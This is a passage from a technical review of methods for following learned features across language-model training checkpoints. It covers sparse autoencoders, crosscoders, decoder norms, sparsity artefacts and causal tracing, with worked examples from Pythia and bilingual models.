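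At the earliest checkpoints, most latents were mixed and fired on apparently random fragments. By the middle of training, more were specific to one language and often to one token, such as "known". The share of mixed latents then rose again, but many of these now had a clear meaning, such as one that fired where a text defines a term, in either language. The team concluded that the model first learns each language separately and then links the two, and that it learns about tokens before concepts.

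The language shares include every latent, so sampling error is small. The hand labels are weaker evidence because they are subjective and cover 100 latents, which gives a share near 50% a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The published version, by Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, replaces the hand labels with a score for each latent:

$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{meaning}}}{H_{\text{token}}}$$

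$H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy of the tokens that strongly activate the latent, and $H_{\text{meaning}}$ is the entropy after grouping tokens with similar embeddings. Suppose 50% of a latent's strong activations are on "keys", 40% on "locks" and 10% on "the", and the grouping puts "keys" with "locks". Then $H_{\text{token}}$ is 1.36 bits and $H_{\text{meaning}}$ is 0.47 bits, so $R$ is about 0.66. A latent that fires on only one token has an $R$ of 1 by definition, so a rise in the average $R$ can come from single-token latents, which also occur in untrained models. The groups come from the embeddings of a fully trained model, so an early latent's $R$ depends on similarities that the model may not have learned yet.

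This version covers all layers of five models with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. In layer 14 of the largest, the mixed share fell between about 400 million and 4 billion training tokens and then rose, while the score stayed high. The rise was clearest in middle layers and larger models. Because the pattern recurs across model sizes, it is unlikely to be an accident of one SAE run.

Shares don't show how individual latents changed. The mixed share would rise if separate English and Japanese latents for "key" merged into a bilingual one, but also if the bilingual latent were new and displaced other latents from the dictionary. The dictionary is also the same size at every checkpoint, so a larger share for one type means a smaller share for the others. But such statistics may need less data than matching latents does. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens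 performed nearly as well as the 500-million-token reference in one-latent probing, even though they had few latents in common with it.

Inaba and colleagues also tested whether the bilingual latents affect prediction. They ran the finished 3.7-billion-parameter model, kept 5,000 latents of one type in layer 14, decoded them, and added a tenth of the result to the same layer of the step-10,000 checkpoint. The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

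| Latents added | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 |
| Bilingual | 18.36 | 25.20 |

Bilingual latents helped most in both languages and gave the lowest overall perplexity in all nine combinations of strength and number of latents that the team tried. The improvement suggests that the unfinished model already uses some of the final directions much as the finished model does, which gives some support to backward application from step 10,000 onwards. It is weaker evidence that bilingual content explains the advantage of these latents, because they may simply carry more of the finished model's state, and the experiment does not compare them with other latents that carry as much.

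### Starting each SAE from the previous one

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. The method trains a chain of SAEs. The SAE for step 0 starts from random weights. Each later SAE starts from the trained weights of the one before it and continues training on the new checkpoint's activations, which the team calls recurrent initialisation. Latent 300 in one SAE therefore begins as latent 300 of the previous one, so the researcher can follow it by number.

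This also takes little compute. For layer 4 of Pythia-410M, the first SAE was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The total for all 57 checkpoints is 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every SAE were trained on 300 million.

The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent moves an activation by at most about $\eta L G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ bounds the size of the gradient and $L$ bounds how strongly the activation responds to the weights. This makes the method plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a latent keeps its identity, because after step 23,000 their checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart and the bound between them is 5,000 times as large.

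By reading each latent's top examples, the team distinguished token-level latents, which fire mostly on one token, from concept-level latents, which fire on several related tokens. They describe three phases:

- **Initialisation and warm-up.** Token-level latents are already present, and most other latents look like noise.
- **Emergent phase.** Concept-level latents take shape. The paper's examples come from steps 5,000 to 11,000.
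- **Convergent phase.** Both types settle into stable meanings.

In a sample of 256 latents, some fired on the same token throughout training, some shifted to another token or concept, and some went from noise to a recognisable meaning. One latent for the word "firm" fired at step 0 on both "a firm threat" and "the US firm". By the end of training, its top examples were all about companies.

The early token-level latents agree with the results from untrained transformers but not with the bilingual study, which found mostly random fragments at steps 10 and 100. The studies used different models, layers and SAEs, and neither tested why their results differ. One possible reason is that 32,768 latents are too few for the bilingual model's vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens.

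### The progress measure

To put numbers on these phases, Xu and colleagues take the $n = 25$ examples that activate latent $i$ most at the final checkpoint. An example is a token together with its context. They then compute the activations of these same examples at every checkpoint $t$ and compare them with randomly chosen ones:

$$M_i(t) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a<b} \cos\big(x_a^t,\, x_b^t\big) \;-\; \bar{S}_{\text{random}}(t)$$

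Here $x_a^t$ is the activation for example $a$, and $\bar{S}_{\text{random}}(t)$ is the average cosine between random examples. If the average cosine is 0.7 between the 25 examples and 0.2 between random ones, the measure is 0.5. A second version replaces each activation with its list of latent values from the SAE at that checkpoint.

For token-level latents, the measure was high from the start because the same token always enters the network with the same vector. For concept-level latents, it started low, rose and levelled off, mostly without a sudden jump. Latents for word forms such as "utilized" and "utilizing" fell in between, partly because many of their example pairs share a token. If 15 examples contain one form and 10 the other, 150 of the 300 pairs have the same token. Half of the pairs can therefore be similar before the model has learned any connection between the forms, so only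 the rise above the starting value is evidence of learning.

The random term can also distort the curve. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations pointed the same way. When random examples have an average cosine of 0.99, the measure cannot exceed 0.01, so every feature appears to vanish. Plotting the two terms separately would show this.

The team also measured the cosine between each latent's decoder direction during training and its final direction. Most directions moved substantially, and the cosines similarly started low, rose rapidly and then plateaued. Many latents kept changing direction after their meaning had settled, and in such cases backward application gives a false absence.

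Some of that movement may come from the SAE rather than the model, because a latent can also move when the SAE keeps training on unchanged activations. A researcher could measure this by training the SAE for another 15 million tokens on the same checkpoint and checking how far its directions move. Neither of the paper's control experiments does this.

### Whether warm starting creates the continuity

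Many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so an SAE initialised at one of them tends to stay close to it during training. Warm starting therefore makes the SAEs for neighbouring checkpoints similar whether or not the model's features persist. If a feature disappears, its latent may move to another nearby feature, and the replacement will look like a single feature changing its meaning.

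This concern applies to the histories of individual latents, the movement of decoder directions and the version of the progress measure based on latent values, which all depend on the chain. Warm starting cannot explain why the curves for the progress measure on activations are smooth, because that measure uses only the final SAE, and only to choose the examples.

In one of two control experiments, Xu and colleagues compared the last SAE in the chain with an SAE trained in the ordinary way on the final checkpoint. The two had similar loss, explained variance and L0. This shows that the chain produces a normal SAE, but two SAEs can match on all three measures and still have different latents.

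The other control reverses the chain, starting with an SAE for the final checkpoint and fine-tuning it backwards through the earlier ones. The team wanted to check whether latents formed at step 0 use up the dictionary and leave no room for later concepts. The progress curves and direction changes looked much the same in the reversed chain, which is good evidence against that problem. But the reversed chain also uses warm starting, so it would show continuity too if warm starting were the cause. The paper compares general patterns in the two chains and does not report whether a given feature has the same history in both.

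A stronger control would build two forward chains from different seeds, match their latents at the final checkpoint, and check whether matched latents have the same history. Another would continue a chain on a model from a different training run. If latents appeared to keep their meanings across the switch between runs as often as between neighbouring checkpoints, the continuity would be a product of the method. Stanford's GPT-2 replications, which the team already used, include five runs of each size that could serve for this test.

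Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many early latents cannot be followed to the end of training, and they describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying general dynamics rather than for strict tracking. It is better evidence for what happens to concept-level latents as a group than for how a single latent changes.

### Examples chosen from the final checkpoint

The progress measure has a separate problem, because its examples come from the final checkpoint. A feature that formed at step 5,000 and disappeared by step 50,000 has no latent in the final SAE, so the history omits it and will tend to show features forming but hardly any being lost. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with the "firm" latent, whose final examples are all companies. Following them backwards leaves out uses such as "a firm threat".

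Choosing examples at the final checkpoint can even produce a rising curve without any learning. Suppose a model's activations drift at random during training and are no better organised at the end than at the start. The 25 examples would be similar at the final checkpoint because the researcher selected them for activating the same latent there. They would be fairly similar at slightly earlier checkpoints and no more similar than random examples at much earlier ones, so the measure would rise smoothly and peak at the end.

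To test for this, a researcher can also choose examples with the SAE from, say, step 20,000 and follow them through both earlier and later checkpoints. If the curve peaks at step 20,000 and falls on either side, the selection accounts for much of its shape. If it rises to that point and then stays high, the feature probably formed and survived. Examples chosen without any SAE, such as a list of sentences with plural subjects, avoid the problem but work only for properties the researcher already thought to look for.

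The choice of checkpoints can hide lost features in the same way. He et al. fitted a single dictionary to Pythia-1B's readout rows at 32 checkpoints, and 24.1% of its features were strong early in training and weaker later. When they fitted another dictionary to the same model's rows using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02%.

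## Following features with one dictionary for all checkpoints

If each checkpoint has its own SAE, a researcher has to match latents across the SAEs afterwards. A crosscoder avoids this step by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they describe as preliminary. They proposed using it to follow features across layers and compare models, and two later studies applied it to pretraining checkpoints.

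### One list of latents, one decoder per checkpoint

The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint $c$ and records the activation $x^c$ at the chosen layer. For each token, the crosscoder computes a single list of latent values $z$ from all these activations together. It then rebuilds each activation with that checkpoint's own decoder:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c x^c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^c = b_{\text{dec}}^c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^c$$

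Latent $i$ has one value per token but a separate decoder direction $d_i^c$ for each checkpoint. With an L1 penalty, the joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert x^c - \hat{x}^c \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i^c \rVert_2$$

As in some SAEs, the penalty includes the length of the decoder direction, so rescaling a latent does not lower it.

A crosscoder solves the rotation problem that arises when the final SAE is applied to earlier checkpoints. In the example of that problem, plural subjects had the activation (2, 0) in the final model and (1.2, 1.6) at an earlier checkpoint. A crosscoder can represent both with one latent that has a value of 2 on these tokens, with the direction (1, 0) for the final model and (0.6, 0.8) for the earlier one. The latent has the same index at both checkpoints, so researchers don't need to match latents between them.

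This holds only within one crosscoder. A second crosscoder trained from a different seed will probably learn partly different latents, as SAEs do, so a claim about a single latent still needs a baseline from crosscoders trained with other seeds.

Because the encoder combines all checkpoints to compute the shared values, the final model's activation may be enough to switch a latent on. Evidence that the early model represents the feature therefore has to come from the early checkpoint's decoder, not from the latent being active.

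A crosscoder's size grows with the number of checkpoints it covers. One crosscoder discussed below has 98,304 latents and covers 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, where each activation is a vector of 768 numbers. Its encoders and decoders contain about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the language model.

### Decoder norm as a measure of strength

If the model lacks a feature at some checkpoint, a nonzero decoder direction there adds error whenever the latent fires, and it also raises the penalty. Training should therefore shrink that direction towards zero. For this reason researchers read its length $\lVert d_i^c \rVert$, the decoder norm, as the strength of the feature at checkpoint $c$. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

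$$\text{RelDec}_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{2} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{1} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{2} \rVert}$$

It is 0 if the latent contributes only to the first checkpoint, 1 if it contributes only to the second, and 0.5 if the norms are equal. Some papers instead use $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + (\lVert d_i^2 \rVert - \lVert d_i^1 \rVert)/\max(\lVert d_i^1 \rVert, \lVert d_i^2 \rVert)\big)$. For norms of 1 and 3, the first formula gives 0.75 and the second 0.83, so a cutoff chosen for one formula does not apply to the other.

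A latent's decoder norm can be nonzero before the model has learned anything. Ignoring the penalty and the other latents, the best decoder vector for a latent that equals 1 on certain tokens is the average of their activations. Suppose an untrained model gives every word an unrelated vector of length 1. The average of $n$ such vectors has length about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so at step 0 a latent for one word has a norm of 1 and a latent for four words has a norm of about 0.5. Only latents for broad groups of words start near zero, with a norm of about 0.1 for a group of 100.

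Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked the decoder norm against probes. For each latent of a small crosscoder on Pythia-160M, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activations alone, whether the latent fires. The probe's error fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87 across latents. This is good evidence that the norm follows how easily a feature can be read from the activations. But a strong average correlation doesn't rule out cases where the norm is near zero and the probe still succeeds, and in those cases a near-zero norm would not show that the feature is absent.

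### When features form in Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens of text. They chose 32 of the 154 public checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000, and 12 from the rest of training.

They replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the hyperbolic tangent. For each latent and checkpoint, $\omega_i^c$ is the average of $\tanh(z_i \lVert d_i^c \rVert)$ over a batch, and the penalty is

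$$\lambda \sum_c \sum_i \omega_i^c \Big(1 + \frac{\omega_i^c}{\omega_0}\Big)$$

The second term in the brackets discourages latents that fire very often, and the constant $\omega_0$ sets how strongly. The hyperbolic tangent levels off, so contributions of 0.1, 1 and 3 receive penalties of about 0.10, 0.76 and 0.995. Making a strong contribution stronger therefore adds almost no penalty, which limits shrinkage. For weak contributions, however, the penalty rises as fast as under L1.

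They also added a JumpReLU gate, which sets $z_i$ to zero at checkpoint $c$ unless $z_i \lVert d_i^c \rVert$ exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$. If the threshold is 0.1, $z_i$ must exceed 0.1 for the latent to fire at a checkpoint where $\lVert d_i^c \rVert$ is 1, and must exceed 2 where $\lVert d_i^c \rVert$ is 0.05. The same latent can therefore be active at one checkpoint and inactive at another.

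These crosscoders rebuilt each checkpoint's activations about as well as SAEs trained separately on that checkpoint with the same settings. Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed at step 0, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly weakened. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. The checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so these latents began to form in the same interval in which Pythia-1B learned subject–verb agreement.

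Most latents in the later group persisted once they formed, with a norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That is a high threshold for them, because only 21 of the checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later. A latent that forms at step 1,000 has to last almost to the end of training to pass it.

The latents' directions changed sharply at about the same time. A typical latent's direction before step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to its direction just after, and from then on it rotated slowly. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint would therefore miss most of the features the model already had before step 1,000.

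The broad pattern also appeared in two other training runs of Pythia-160M, in a GPT-2 replication, with different text, and with only 16 checkpoints, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one crosscoder.

The evidence that complex features form later is weaker. A language model rated 100 latents for complexity, and the ratings correlated at 0.31 with the step at which each latent peaked, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer for specific types of latent. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction latents, which help to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

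### A statistical phase and a feature-learning phase

The training loss falls quickly before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two phases. In the statistical phase, the model learns how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. Its predictions rapidly approached both distributions, and its loss came close to the lowest value possible with those statistics alone. A model limited to those statistics would favour "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", because it would predict the verb from "cabinet" and ignore "keys".

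In the feature-learning phase, sparse features lower the loss further. To measure how much room the features take up, the team computed a dimensionality for each latent:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1. For three features that share a plane at 120 degrees, each $D_i$ is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the three values add up to 2, the dimension of the plane. In both Pythia models, the total of the $D_i$ values fell at first, then began to rise around when new features started to form. In Pythia-160M it reached about 70% of the available dimensions.

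The evidence for the statistical phase is strong because it comes from the model's predictions and does not depend on the crosscoder. The claim that few features form during that phase is less certain because it depends on decoder norms, and the penalty can hide features that are still weak.

### From features to task performance

Ge and colleagues then estimated how much each latent contributes to agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", which has the same structure as the running example. They used attribution patching with integrated gradients on pairs of plural and singular sentences.

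Latents for plural nouns became important first, followed by latents that mark the phrase between subject and verb or the end of that phrase. At each checkpoint, removing a few tens of the top latents destroyed the verb preference, and keeping only those latents largely preserved it. Random sets of the same size had far less effect. In the name task, removing the top latents also damaged the behaviour, but keeping only those latents did not restore it.

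These results connect the growth of particular latents to the growth of a skill, which decoder norms alone can't do. They are weaker evidence of how the mechanism changed. Three latents had the largest effect in succession, which the team interprets as one component replacing another. But two of the three mark the end of the phrase, the later one more accurately, so they could equally be one feature that became more precise and that the crosscoder recorded as two.

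### Causal effects at three checkpoints

*Crosscoding Through Time*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, uses fewer checkpoints and relies more on causal effects. The team trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. Each crosscoder covered two or three checkpoints and had 16,384 latents. Each was trained with an L1 penalty on 400 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one A100 for three checkpoints.

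To choose checkpoints, the team looked for jumps in agreement accuracy and for changes in how similar the middle-layer activations were from one checkpoint to the next. For Pythia-1B they chose those after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, which are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 at two million tokens per step. They combined the last three in one crosscoder. These three fall before, just after and long after the model learned agreement by the strict scoring of Yao and colleagues.

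Replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at step 512, the earliest checkpoint, compared with 0.16 at step 2,000 and 0.54 at the end. The team points out that the early model's loss is already high, so a poor reconstruction has less room to make it worse. The small increase at step 512 is therefore weak evidence that the crosscoder describes that checkpoint well, and explained variance would be a better check.

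For each latent, the team estimated the indirect effect of setting it to zero, again with integrated gradients. The score was $\log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$, so a positive effect means that the latent helps the model to choose the right verb. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{\lvert \text{IE}_i^c \rvert}{\sum_{c'} \lvert \text{IE}_i^{c'} \rvert}$$

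One latent in Pythia-1B fires on plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers", and has the entry [0.02, 0.68, 0.30]. Effects of 0.01, 0.34 and 0.15, which sum to 0.50, would produce this entry, but so would effects ten times as large. RelIE therefore shows when a latent matters most but not how much it matters. The drop from 0.68 to 0.30 also does not prove that the model came to rely less on this feature, because the final checkpoint has the worst reconstruction and part of the feature may lie in the reconstruction error. RelIE uses absolute values, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and harms equally at another also looks shared.

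The table shows a selection of entries for Pythia-1B.

| Latent fires on | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Plural nouns in technical text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

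The team concludes that the model moves from detectors for particular words and endings to more abstract grammatical ones, and that its features keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. Both conclusions agree with the results of Ge and colleagues. The team labelled the latents by hand without seeing the RelIE values, which guards against choosing labels to fit the conclusions. But many important latents had no recognisable meaning.

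To validate RelIE, the team removed the ten most important latents for each task one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The ratio of the damages had an average rank correlation with RelIE of 0.95 for both Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. Its correlation with the relative decoder norm was 0.79 for Pythia-1B and 0.84 for OLMo-1B. RelIE's advantage is partly built in, because it estimates the effect of the same removal on the same score, so the experiment mainly shows that the gradient estimate is accurate enough here. It also shows that the decoder norm, which ignores the task, can be misleading for a particular task. On one task, between steps 64 and 512, its correlation was only 0.32.

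In BLOOM-1B, the team counted how many of the ten latents most important for agreement in one language were also in the top ten for another. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion training tokens and was much higher at 341 billion. This resembles the fall and rise of mixed latents in the bilingual English–Japanese models.

The team attributes the rise to shared grammar, but its lists of latents support this only weakly. At least seven latents specific to the last checkpoint appear in both the English and the French list. Two detect punctuation or brackets, and the team found no interpretation for the other five.

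### How the sparsity penalty creates false differences

Some latents that seem specific to one checkpoint are artifacts of the training loss. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways an L1 penalty can cause this.

In **complete shrinkage**, the penalty pushes a feature's decoder norm at a checkpoint to zero even though the feature exists there. SAEs have the same kind of shrinkage, but here it acts on each checkpoint separately. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty shortens a feature's contribution by 0.2 at every checkpoint. A contribution of length 2 at the final checkpoint loses a tenth of its length, while the same feature's contribution of length 0.2 at an early checkpoint disappears. The relative decoder norm is then 1, as it would be if the early model didn't have the feature at all.

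In a study of training, this makes gradual growth look sudden. If a feature's true lengths at four checkpoints are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the crosscoder shows 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The feature seems to appear at the third checkpoint and then triple in length, although its true length doubled at every step.

The second artefact, **latent decoupling**, splits one feature into two latents that each reconstruct it at only one checkpoint. If a feature has a value of 1 and decoder directions of length 1 at both checkpoints, one shared latent adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the L1 penalty. Two separate latents give the same reconstruction and also add 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2.

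Splitting a feature into two checkpoint-specific latents can even save a latent when the feature fires on slightly different words at the two checkpoints. Suppose the early model's plural feature fires on "keys" and, wrongly, on "bus", while the later one fires on "keys" and "people". Describing this accurately with a shared latent takes three latents: one for "keys" at both checkpoints, one for "bus" at the first and one for "people" at the second. Two checkpoint-specific latents reconstruct the activations equally well, but they make it look as if one plural feature disappeared and another formed.

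The tangent penalty does not prevent this either. It too is a sum over checkpoints, so moving one checkpoint's contribution to an otherwise unused latent does not increase the penalty. Only the limited size of the dictionary discourages needless splits. This fits what Ge and colleagues found for repeated passages of text, where three latents were each present during a different period of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one latent for this concept was active at each checkpoint, but the total number over training rose with the size of the dictionary. Ge and colleagues suggest that the feature's firing pattern changed slightly during training, which may also be true.

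Such splits occurred mostly among latents that fire often. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues similarly report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several things. A latent that fires often but exists for only part of training is therefore especially suspect.

RelIE inherits both artefacts. If a latent's decoder direction is zero at some checkpoint, removing the latent changes nothing there, so its indirect effect is zero. The latent for regular plural nouns, which has 99% of its effect at step 2,000, may be an example. The final Pythia-1B still handles regular plurals, so it has probably not lost the feature. Other latents may have taken over this latent's role, or the crosscoder may have split the feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* also uses the same penalty coefficient, dictionary size, learning rate and batch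 size as *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which chose these values by intuition and did not tune them systematically. Since the coefficient determines which features disappear, the analysis would be worth repeating with a smaller one.

### Detecting the artefacts and the BatchTopK remedy

Minder and colleagues test a latent that seems exclusive to the newer of two models by checking whether its direction also helps to explain the older model's activations. They find the scale $\beta$ that fits best:

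$$\beta_i^{\text{old}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta\, z_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{new}} - x^{\text{old}} \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here the sum runs over tokens. They compute $\beta_i^{\text{new}}$ in the same way and take the ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^{\text{old}} / \beta_i^{\text{new}}$. A ratio near 0 is evidence that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. For example, scales of 0.7 for the old model and 0.9 for the new one give a ratio of 0.78, so the latent is not exclusive to the new model. They then repeat the test separately on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error to find out why a shared feature looked new. A shrunken feature shows up in the error, and a decoupled one shows up in the reconstruction.

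They fix this by training the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps the latents with the largest values of $z_i \sum_c \lVert d_i^c \rVert$ in each batch. BatchTopK has no penalty on length, so nothing pushes a weak decoder direction to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, so representing "keys" with two latents uses two places when one would be enough.

The next table counts latents that appeared only in the fine-tuned model and shows how many were false, meaning that $\nu$ was above 0.6.

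| Models compared | L1: latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and its chat version | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-1B and its chat version | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen-1.5B reasoning model before and after more training | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

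The paper gives a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK in the last two rows, but BatchTopK had no latents to judge there, so its rate is undefined. The results for the chat models are convincing. BatchTopK also found more latents that really were specific to the chat model. For Gemma and its chat version, 301 latents had ratios below 0.2 with BatchTopK, compared with 13 with L1. The 301 include some outside the 134 in the table.

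A causal test supports the same conclusion. The team added latents to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on them, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. At the start of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by relative norm did not identify the important ones.

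Minder and colleagues tested the remedy on models before and after fine-tuning, which are much more alike than an early and a late checkpoint from pretraining. Three difficulties are likely to be worse in pretraining.

The test for false latents assumes that a shared feature has the same direction in both models. If plurals lie along (0, 1) at step 512 and along (1, 0) at the end, the final direction explains nothing at step 512, and $\nu$ is 0 even if the feature is equally strong at both steps. The near right angles around step 1,000 suggest that this problem will be common. A probe trained on the early checkpoint's activations avoids it because the probe can find the feature along any direction.

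BatchTopK also favours shared latents. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models over one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. The imbalance grows with 32 checkpoints, where a latent that reduces the error by 0.1 at every checkpoint, or 3.2 in total, is selected over one that reduces it by 1 at each of three. The crosscoder may therefore leave out short-lived features. The team tried selecting latents separately for each model, but most of the extra exclusive latents this produced were artefacts.

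No version of the crosscoder distinguishes a new feature from an old one that has started to fire on different text. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma contained 109 pairs of latents that had nearly the same direction, with one latent in each pair for each model. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, so a single shared latent would have described them badly. If a feature for plural nouns expands during training from regular to irregular nouns, a researcher has to compare directions as well as norms to recognise it as the same feature.

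### Activations of different lengths

The joint loss adds squared errors across checkpoints, so the checkpoint with the largest activations influences it most. If activations are ten times as large at the end of training as at the start, the same relative error counts 100 times as much there. The crosscoder will then fit the late checkpoint well and the early one poorly. A fixed L1 penalty also erases more of the early features, because they are smaller.

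Ge and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations to have the same average length at every checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* doesn't mention any rescaling, which makes its decoder norms harder to compare across checkpoints. RelIE is less affected by differences in activation scale because it measures effects on the output, but it still depends on which features the crosscoder learned.

Rescaling also makes each norm depend on everything else in the activation. Suppose an activation consists of a part for the token, of length 6, and a perpendicular part for its position in the text, of length 8, so its total length is 10. Later in training, the position part shrinks to 4.5 and the total falls to 7.5. Rescaling this later activation to length 10 stretches the unchanged token part from 6 to 8, so the token feature seems to have grown by a third.

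This happened in the GPT-2 replication, where position vectors were very long at the start of training, so latents that existed from step 0 seemed to peak later. If one direction instead comes to dominate the activations during training, as massive activations do in some finished models, every other feature can seem to fade. This could partly explain the slow weakening of early latents in Pythia. Multiplying each decoder norm by its checkpoint's original average length and dividing by the common length restores the original scale and shows whether the feature itself changed.

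## Tracing causes at successive checkpoints

Causal tracing does not require a learned dictionary, and a label such as L13 H7 in Pythia-1B refers to the same head throughout training, so researchers don't have to match components between checkpoints. They can run the same trace on the same prompts at every checkpoint and plot each component's effect against the training step. The curve shows when a component begins to affect the output and whether that effect lasts. If one component's effect fades while another's grows, researchers can use path patching to test whether the second has taken over the first one's function.

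### Recovery at early checkpoints

The prompts stay the same during training, but the gap between the clean and corrupted runs grows as the model learns the task. If restoring one state raises the logit difference between "are" and "is" by 0.10 at every checkpoint, it closes a smaller fraction of that gap as training continues.

| Checkpoint | Gap between clean and corrupted runs | Raw effect of the patch | Normalised recovery |
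|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 0.10 | 200% |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Late | 4.0 | 0.10 | 2.5% |

On a plot of recovery, the component would appear to dominate early training and then fade, although its raw effect never changes. The early figure is also mostly noise. If the average gap of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.04, its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. A true gap of 0.13 would give a recovery of 77%, a gap of 0.01 would give 1,000%, and a gap of −0.03 would give −333%. Because the interval for the gap includes zero, the recovery has no finite 95% interval.

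It is safer to plot the gap and the raw effect as separate curves, each with an interval over prompts, and to report recovery only where the gap exceeds a minimum set in advance. For example, the rule could require the lower end of the gap's interval to exceed a tenth of the final gap (0.4 here), which would leave recovery blank at the early checkpoint. Readers also need the gap to interpret the raw effect, since an effect of 0.10 is large when the gap is 0.05 and negligible when it is 4.0.

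For tracing, the gap between the two prompts' logit differences matters more than whether the model answers correctly. Suppose the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" equals −1.0 after "The keys to the cabinet" and −1.5 after "The key to the cabinet". The model prefers "is" both times, but researchers can still trace what causes the gap of 0.5. The prompts should therefore stay the same across checkpoints. Meng and colleagues kept only prompts that their finished model completed correctly. Applying that filter at each checkpoint would leave only the easiest prompts early in training, so a change in the curve could come from the change in prompts.

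Raw effects need to be compared with a noise floor, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls that can supply one. The first patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The second patches the circuit's own heads with values from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens. In the running example, the first control would patch random heads at position 4 instead of L13 H7. If patching L13 H7 at some checkpoint has no larger effect than patching the random heads, there is no evidence yet that L13 H7 has a special role.

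Intervals computed over prompts don't capture differences between training runs, so *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of recovery across seeds. It also shows that recovery alone can mislead. Restoring the inputs to a second-layer attention block brought one copying task back to its clean accuracy, but removing that block's attention left the task largely intact. Testing both restoration and removal at each checkpoint guards against dating the arrival of a component that the model doesn't need.

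### When a component begins to matter

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of a component forming during training. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and raises that token's score. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the score of "sat". The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the next position.

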